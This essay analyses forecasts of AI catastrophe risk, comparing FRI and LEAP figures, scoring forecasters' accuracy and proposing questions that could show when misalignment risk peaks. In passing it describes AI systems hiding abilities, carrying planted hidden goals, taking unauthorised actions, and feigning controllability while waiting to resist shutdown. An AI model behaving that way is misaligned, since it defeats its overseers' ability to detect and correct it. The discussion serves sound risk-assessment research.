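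The question about AI writing AI has held up best. AI is getting closer to the capability the question requires, but there is no public evidence of the unauthorised conduct, so the question increasingly tests how AI behaves when it has the means to act alone. A yes could shorten the time between the first transformative systems and AI far more capable than humans. Aligned AI would then have less time to help with the later systems, which would weaken the main argument for an early peak. But a yes would also mean that developers had failed to control an AI at the earlier stage, so forecasters on both sides could count it as evidence for their view.

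## Forecasters' accuracy and later estimates of AI risk

The low forecasts in FRI's studies are credible mainly because most came from superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy that now includes some questions about AI. FRI had recruited the skeptics from its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity between June and October 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, much as in the 2023 study.

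The two groups' forecasts were much closer on many shorter-term questions. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

### Forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and FRI scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, with figures from FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

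| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert expected AI to win olympiad gold in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

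The experts' forecasts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters' did. Multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but this assumes the results are independent. Rapid improvement in language models probably explains all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

The superforecasters' caution worked better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A habit of expecting slow change would explain the superforecasters' results in both fields, and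 Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the skeptics' low forecasts of catastrophe also assumed slow change.

Neither group's record is a strong reason to defer to its forecasts. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the medians were still no more accurate than the rule that extended the trend.

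FRI also compared participants' accuracy with their forecasts of risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero. The resolved questions therefore give no reason to favor either 3% or 0.38%. This is a weak test, since someone could score well by being right about hydrogen and nuclear weapons without any insight into AI. It also doesn't show when risk peaks, because the AI questions were about how fast AI would improve, not which level of capability would be dangerous.

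More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Risk estimates after the misses

The newest estimates come from FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. In 2022, it had asked about deaths on the same scale, so the results can be roughly compared. The 2026 medians appear in Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article (2026).

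| AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, forecast in 2022 | 12% | 2.13% |
| By 2100, forecast in 2026 | 5% | 2.4% |
| By 2050, forecast in 2026 | 2% | 0.88% |
| By 2030, forecast in 2026 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The superforecasters' median has barely changed, while the experts' has more than halved. But the two surveys had different participants, so the figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. LEAP's experts include economists and industry leaders, which may account for much of the fall in the experts' median.

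Superforecasters did raise their estimates of AI's importance. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, FRI asked LEAP's members to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the average rating among superforecasters who answered both times rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the rise among experts. The median superforecaster now expects AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert expects.

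Forecasters can consistently expect faster progress and the same risk. The skeptics in the 2023 study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If they became certain that it would arrive by then and changed nothing else, their median forecast of existential catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12/0.9). However, they also expected centuries to pass between powerful AI and the displacement of humans. If the missed benchmarks suggest that this interval is also too long, the skeptics should expect some of the harm they placed after 2100 to occur this century, and their forecast should rise by much more.

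FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's forecast depends on the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
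| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The rapid column is the part of LEAP most relevant to the dispute about when risk peaks. In that column, about nine-tenths of the century's risk falls after 2030, when AI already rivals the best humans, and half falls after 2050. Subtracting each median from the next gives an added risk of roughly 0.2 percentage points a year from 2030 to 2050 and 0.1 after that. The typical expert apparently does not think the danger would be over if humanity survived two decades alongside such systems.

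That fits a late peak in misalignment risk only loosely. The scenario does not specify how capable AI becomes after 2030. Participants also considered engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation, not just AI that turns against people, so the later risk could be mostly from misuse.

Superforecasters are more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. Their median chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 is 70%, compared with 62% for experts. Superforecasters put the chance of AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity by the same date at about one-eightieth of their figure for the smaller event, and experts put it at about one-thirtieth of theirs. Both groups think AI will probably do serious harm, but they differ more over whether the harm would reach that larger scale. Many of the skeptics'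 arguments in 2023 were also about this question.

Estimates from other sources are harder to compare with these. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the median answer was 10% and the middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25%. That question included extreme disempowerment, which people could survive. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people. Their forecasts were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, which is compatible with LEAP's figures.

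Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, FRI tested AI forecasters on conditional forecasts, and they did significantly worse. Every crux needs conditional forecasts, so their success on ordinary questions does not yet justify replacing people with them in studies like FRI's.

### How near superforecasters are to 5%

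The skeptics' top crux depends on whether, by 2030, the tournament's superforecasters will have raised their median forecast of extinction to 5%. There seems to be no comparable recent figure. FRI does not appear to have published a new extinction forecast from the whole 2022 group, and LEAP asked different superforecasters about a less extreme outcome.

The LEAP figure still works as a rough ceiling. Unless extinction came very gradually, an AI that killed everyone would also kill more than 10% of people within five years, so the panel's median for extinction should be no higher than 2.4%. In 2022, the superforecasters' median for extinction was about 18% of their median for catastrophe. If that ratio still holds, their extinction forecast is now about

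2.4% × (0.38/2.13) ≈ 0.43%

and would have to rise almost twelvefold to reach the threshold. The survey closed in June 2026, before the breach of Hugging Face and the incidents that followed, so a newer one might give a higher number. It would take a very large change of mind to bring a yes within reach.

### A nearer date and a lower threshold

Forecasts of harm that most people would survive can have much earlier deadlines. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in the five years to late 2030. The study, run from MIT and the University of Queensland, used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

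The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments added no new precautions. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation. With pragmatic precautions, the estimates stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

These numbers cover a much broader range of harm than the 3% chance of extinction by 2100. Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people (about one person in 8,000), cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* reports that, even with precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic environmental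 harm at 12% and of catastrophic inequality and unemployment at 11%, neither of which has much to do with extinction.

The methods also differ. The headline figures assume that nobody adds precautions, while FRI's unconditional forecasts have to allow for them. The headline figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, whereas FRI mostly reports medians. The headline figures can't be added up into a total risk (eighteen risks of at least 10% would give at least 180%) because the categories overlap, as GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes.

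Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. A comparison with LEAP suggests how much the choice of panel and wording matters. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of their smaller disaster by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031, which together imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The MIT panel gave a higher figure to a single category of risk by 2030, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high. The intangible harms might explain part of the difference, but they probably also make the forecasts harder to resolve, because people can count deaths more easily than they can agree on whether damage to democratic norms has reached civilisation scale.

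The study has little bearing on when misalignment risk will peak, because its "dangerous capabilities" category combines misuse, misalignment and accidents, and its five-year period may end before anyone can compare the first transformative systems with much stronger ones.

### The objection that nobody can validate these numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on any of the long-range figures. They reposted the essay in October 2026, adding that estimates were still no more rigorous than in 2024.

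They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or a good track record. Car insurers can use data on past accidents, and astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of observed small asteroid impacts to large ones. They say extinction by AI has no comparable past events or reliable theory. Nor does a good track record in other subjects justify a forecast of it, just as forecasting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict an alien landing.

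They add a statistical argument. Suppose forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event, and forecaster G does too but never gives less than 1%. G overestimates rare events, perhaps enormously, yet G's score hardly suffers. If *ε* is G's minimum forecast, only a fraction *ε* of events are rare enough for it to matter, and G loses roughly *ε* on each under logarithmic scoring. The average loss is therefore about *ε*². Random variation in an average score over *N* events shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, so the loss becomes visible only when

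*N* ≈ 1/*ε*⁴ = 1/0.01⁴ = 100 million

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect this kind of error in practice. But the huge number depends on their example, in which F and G forecast different events and most of the events are not rare. A test of only rare events could be far shorter. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If none happened, that would be fairly good evidence that she overestimates such risks. This test is impossible for AI because nobody has 300 independent events resembling human extinction, so the obstacle is again the lack of similar cases.

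Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, since people who fear AI are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. A commenter under the essay replied that if the probabilities are this unreliable, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary. Their answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. Someone can accept this political principle without thinking the risk is low.

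Forecasters have defended assigning probabilities to rare or unique events mostly by arguing that the alternatives are worse. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, written while she worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, Hickman (2024) argues that such probabilities can be useful for policy. She says that stating them lets others track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they complement tools such as scenario planning. Karger has said that policymakers already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them, and that explicit numbers help people see where they disagree. He also concedes that researchers do not know how to elicit reliable forecasts of very unlikely events.

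These are good reasons to record the numbers, but they do not make them accurate. Tracking who predicts AI progress well would help with extinction forecasts only if the same people also tended to predict extinction risk well, and the tournament's results so far give no sign that they do.

The objection applies to only part of a short-dated crux. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can show skill at predicting AI milestones, and Narayanan advises FRI on LEAP. But they worry that milestone questions can be ambiguous. In 2024, for instance, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human–machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams. The METR question's third ability, avoiding deactivation, has a similar weakness.

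However well a crux is worded, its resolution tests only one of the forecasts used to calculate its VOI. The answer to the METR question will count for or against Riley's 55% chance of a yes, but it cannot show whether Riley's forecast of catastrophe was reasonable or whether a yes should raise it. FRI could ask Riley for a new forecast of catastrophe after the question resolves, which would test how well Riley predicted the change. VOI rankings can therefore be sound evidence about what would change people's minds without showing whether those changes would make their forecasts more accurate.

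## Questions that ask about the peak itself

A question can have a high VOI without helping to determine when misalignment risk peaks. Suppose a forecaster, Nadia, puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She attributes 8 percentage points of this to the first transformative systems and 12 to AI far more capable than humans, so the early share of her total is 40%. She considers two cruxes, each with a 25% chance of resolving yes.

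Crux A is whether the leading AI companies will halve their safety staff by 2030. Nadia thinks the early and late risks would both double if they do. Crux B is whether the first AI able to automate research will be hard to control. If it is, she thinks the early risk would double but the late risk would fall, because alarmed governments would stop development before anyone built much stronger AI.

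| | Early risk | Late risk | Total risk | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 8% | 12% | 20% | 40% |
| Crux A: yes | 16% | 24% | 40% | 40% |
| Crux A: no | 5.3% | 8% | 13.3% | 40% |
| Crux B: yes | 16% | 4% | 20% | 80% |
| Crux B: no | 5.3% | 14.7% | 20% | 27% |

By the VOI formula, Crux A has a POM of about 7.5% for total risk, three times that of the concerned group's top question for 2030. But the early share stays at 40% whatever the answer, so Crux A scores zero on whether the first transformative systems will have caused the catastrophe, if one happens. Crux B scores about 17% on that question but zero for total risk, so FRI's rankings could miss it.

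Researchers could find questions like Crux B by asking participants for separate early and late forecasts after each answer. They would first need to write down a boundary between the two stages, based on capability rather than date.

### A debate about pace that ended in a bet on mathematics

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a late 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how abruptly AI would transform the world. World output was doubling about every 25 years at the time. Christiano predicted that it would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected a much more sudden change.

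The pace of progress affects the argument for an early peak. If Christiano is right, people will have time to test AI slightly below human level and learn from it before much stronger systems exist, but they may have almost no time for this if Yudkowsky is right.

Yudkowsky also doubted that economic output would reveal the pace, because regulators might keep products such as self-driving cars off the market and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it could win. Metaculus forecasters gave Christiano's prediction a 69% chance at the time, down about 4% after the debate.

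Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on because both expected steady growth for the next few years. According to Astral Codex Ten, the futures they predicted "look the same until you are dead". In the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a 25% chance of four consecutive years before 2045 in which automation made the economy grow by more than 10% a year. This was a looser test than the four-year doubling in his original prediction, which would take growth of about 19% a year. Yudkowsky could hardly have collected before 2045 unless the end of the world looked close.

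One remark in the same thread is more relevant to the peak. Yudkowsky had suggested that a $10 trillion training run was more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was. Christiano replied that he did not expect anyone to spend that much on training one model until after people had "faced down alignment risk". Christiano's forecast places the danger before a measurable milestone, which is unusual in the debate, but the two did not bet on it.

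They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also recorded in advance how a yes would change his views:

- his chance of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%
- his chance of an abrupt "hard takeoff" would rise from 30% to about 50%

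The weighted-average rule implies that a "no" would lower his probability of a hard takeoff to only about 28%. The bet therefore had a POM of about 1.25% for that question, close to the METR question's median score in the concerned group.

An AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how a three-person team at OpenAI trained its experimental model to work on proofs for hours. Someone in the thread at first thought the result did not yet meet the terms. The public challenge behind the bet required developers to release the AI as open source before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky had rejected. Christiano preferred to require only that an AI built before the contest could win gold, as recorded in the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved yes, and Christiano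 confirmed the result.

By the simplest calculation, an onlooker who initially trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now give Yudkowsky's view 67% of the weight (16/24). Christiano suggested this rule but later withdrew it because neither of them had thought carefully about the olympiad. One commenter would have changed the odds by only 5%. Another had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were" by the time the result came in. Christiano had also warned that the bet mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in. The bet produced a clear winner, but the result is weak evidence about the pace of progress and even weaker evidence about when risk peaks.

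### Questions about the years after AGI

Some questions on forecasting platforms measure time from a capability milestone, which avoids much of the confusion between dates and capability. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 such questions. Unless a question specifies otherwise, forecasters must assume that AGI has not caused extinction, which excludes the outcome that matters most for the peak. The median forecast, from only 35 forecasters, is that the world economy will be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI. At that rate it would take almost ten years to double.

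The series includes one question on extinction itself, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). The forecast on Metaculus fell from 2% in October 2025 to 1% by late October 2026.

The five-year period probably covers both stages, so this low estimate is not for early risk alone. The median forecast on the same site is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weakly general AI. Forecasters who care only about their score should also answer close to zero whatever they believe, because nobody can collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

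Another Metaculus question, which has almost the right form, asks when the last human will die if an AI catastrophe causes extinction before 2300. Because it assumes the catastrophe, it separates the timing of the danger from its size. In October 2025, the median answer from 71 forecasters was February 2046. But the date doesn't show how capable AI would be by then.

Combining it with the site's capability forecasts doesn't solve the problem. In October 2026 the median date for weakly general AI was September 2027. Adding 28 months gives superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. The questions use different definitions and attract different people, and adding medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the total. A better version would ask the same people whether, if AI causes extinction, it will begin before or after AI passes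 a specified level of capability.

### Two camps that agreed about the near future

A more deliberate search for strongly held disagreements about the next few years took place in July 2025, at a two-day workshop hosted by the research centre CSET. One participant had co-written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Another was Kapoor, who shares with Narayanan the "AI as Normal Technology" view, which compares AI to electricity or the internet. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* reports that the participants were surprised to find no such disagreements.

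Both sides thought AI might match the best humans on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Neither would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt, act alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Median dates for strong AGI on the *AI 2027* side were 2030, 2033 and 2035. The other side expected people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

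The two sides also predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. If the mathematical results that OpenAI published in October 2026 hold up, that prediction may already look doubtful. The error would count about equally against both sides, so it would barely help show which is right.

One disagreement bore on the peak. Narayanan and Kapoor thought controls other than alignment would help people manage AI's effects. The *AI 2027* team agreed for weaker systems, but expected those controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. Benchmark scores from weak systems can't settle this disagreement. Asterisk reports that the two sides were working on measures that would distinguish their predicted futures before either arrived.

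Yudkowsky and Christiano had much the same problem. People with very different views of advanced AI can expect the same trends to continue for several years, so questions about how fast capabilities will grow may never distinguish between their views. More promising questions would test whether safety methods keep working as AI becomes more capable.

### Four illustrative questions

The questions below are invented examples of that approach. Each depends on a capability milestone and is void if AI does not reach it in time.

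| Question | Event and threshold | Date | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | The first AI that can reliably do month-long research tasks takes unauthorised actions less than half as often as the leading models of 2026 did in the same secret tests | Six months after the milestone, which must come by the end of 2029 | AISI |
| Hidden goals | AI auditors that can manage only week-long tasks find the hidden goal in at least 16 of 20 models that can manage month-long ones | Same as above | An outside evaluator that trained the goals into the models and keeps the answers |
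| Safety research | A year after AI triples the pace of AI research at a leading company, at least six of ten alignment researchers agree that it has sped up their own field as much | One year after the milestone, which must come by the end of 2030 | METR for the milestone, and five researchers chosen by each side for the verdict |
| Control | Two years after AI beats the best human teams on every task in an agreed set, staff can still switch off and retrain the leading system at will | Two years after the milestone, which must come by the end of 2040 | A panel of computer scientists named in advance |

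The next table gives invented forecasts for a typical holder of each view. The last two columns show the probability that an onlooker who starts at 50% should assign to the early-peak view after each answer.

| Question | Early-peak forecast of yes | Late-peak forecast of yes | Trust in early-peak view after yes | After no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 70% | 65% | 52% | 46% |
| Hidden goals | 60% | 35% | 63% | 38% |
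| Safety research | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| Control | 90% | 30% | 75% | 13% |

The misbehaviour question does not separate the two views, because forecasters on both sides would give nearly the same answer. Those who expect a late peak can also expect developers to fix the failures that tests reveal, since the failure these forecasters fear would not appear in such tests. The question might be useful for regulation, but it would hardly change the onlooker's view of when risk peaks.

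The hidden-goals question is better because it tests the early-peak argument's premise that weaker AI can help people check stronger AI. A late-peak forecaster could object that goals planted by an evaluator are easier to find than goals that arise in training. She could add that all 20 models are too weak to take over, so finding their hidden goals is weak evidence about later systems.

Evaluators could partly answer the second objection by repeating the test with larger gaps in ability. If the auditors found 18 of the 20 goals at the smallest gap, 17 at the next and 17 at the largest, the early-peak view would gain some support. A fall from 18 to 12 to 5 would favour the late-peak view. Even a flat trend would have to be extrapolated to AI that could take over, because the tests would not include such AI.

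The safety-research question comes closest to Carlsmith's condition for an early peak, that AI's help must grow as fast as the difficulty of aligning its successors. But people may dispute whether AI has reached the milestone. A threshold of three falls between the two figures for Anthropic, 1.9 from benchmarks and 12 from staff estimates, so the start date could depend on which measure is used.

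The verdict is also subjective. *long list of ai questions* words many of its questions for a "resolution council", a group willing to make such judgements when no simple measure exists. A council drawn equally from both sides could split five to five, and the question would then resolve "no" regardless of what had happened. Forecasters would be predicting how the council votes. This problem would be smaller if the researchers judged unsigned examples of work without knowing which had used AI.

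The control question best distinguishes the two views, but if the late-peak view is right, nobody may survive to record a "no" answer. A "yes" would be informative but not conclusive, because an AI could let staff believe they were in control while it waited for a better chance. The panel would also report only after people had lived alongside the dangerous system for two years, which is too late to help them decide whether to build it.

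Questions that depend on a milestone also produce some forecasts that can't be scored. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts for conditions that people can observe from forecasts for "counterfactual" conditions that they cannot. For example, if AI triples the pace of research, nobody will learn what would have happened to alignment research without that speed-up, so a forecast for that case can't be scored.

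The same paper discusses forecasts that prove wrong because they change what people do. A published forecast of a 30% risk from the first transformative systems might persuade developers to add controls that cut the risk to 10%. Forecasters could partly avoid this problem by giving one figure with the extra controls and another without them, but they could test only the figure whose condition came true.

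### Using AI forecasters to screen questions

Most candidate questions will fail in one of these ways, so researchers need to try many questions. AI forecasting systems make this affordable. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch produces one in about ten minutes for a few dollars.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The estimate took five minutes and cost $8. Another company's AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. Their agreement is encouraging, but nobody will know before 2040 whether they were right.

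Screening a crux for its bearing on the peak takes five forecasts: the chance of a yes, and the early and late risks after each answer. At $8 a forecast, each question would cost $40. Researchers could have screened all 250 or so ideas from FRI's adversarial collaboration for about $10,000, the price of one human forecast. A program could also reject any set of forecasts that broke the weighted-average rule, as FRI's participants' forecasts often did.

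Telling the Future (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that this kind of cheap exploration may be the main use of AI forecasting. Decision-makers need to compare many possibilities and learn what would make each more likely, and human forecasters are usually too slow and expensive for that. The author also finds that AI agents sometimes misapply probability, trust their reasoning too much or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

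AI systems have a strong record on ordinary questions. In September 2026, they took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a competition with a four-month horizon. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* makes a similar claim about FRI's own test. But Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that FRI compared steadily improving AI with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's results, puts AI ahead of the public and behind the best forecasters.

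None of these contests shows that AI can forecast distant risks. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far mostly have short horizons, and many concern entries in datasets. Few developers have had competent AI forecasters long enough to test predictions over several years.

Conditional questions are a more immediate problem. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI systems that did poorly on them in FRI's test didn't seem to fully understand the concept. FRI's experts expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions. In Nadia's example, an AI that overlooked how governments would respond to a yes on Crux B might double its estimates of both the early and the late risk. It would then give the same figures for both cruxes after a yes, and the researchers might discard Crux B, the question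 they were looking for.

Causal questions, such as whether better control of the first transformative systems would itself reduce the later risk, are even harder. An AI could approach them by making a forecast for every combination of the relevant conditions, then comparing forecasts that differ in only one condition. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which would cost about $8,200 at $8 per forecast, though a system that reused its research could spend less.

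FRI is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, then compare the AI's forecast with the actual effect. This can show whether a system can reason about cause and effect at all, but not whether it can identify what makes advanced AI dangerous.

AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Telling one AI to reason like an early-peak forecaster and another like a late-peak one might not correct for this or provide a useful comparison of the two views. FRI's experts told Astral Codex Ten that a similar instruction, to adopt a fast-progress view, raised every AI-related estimate without making the system work out the implications. The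 two AIs might likewise disagree on every candidate question, so their disagreement would not identify the useful ones.

For now, AI forecasters are better suited to discarding weak questions than to choosing the best one. They could flag questions with thresholds that trivial examples would meet, questions that don't name a judge, and questions on which both views predict the same answer. People who hold each view could then spend hours on the twenty or so that remain. *The near term potential of AI forecasting* argues that valuable questions tend to be hard and need something closer to a research project than a few hours of forecasting. Researchers could check the screening by adding a random selection of rejected questions to the human forecasters' set, as FRI did in the conditional trees study, and seeing whether the forecasters also found them uninformative.
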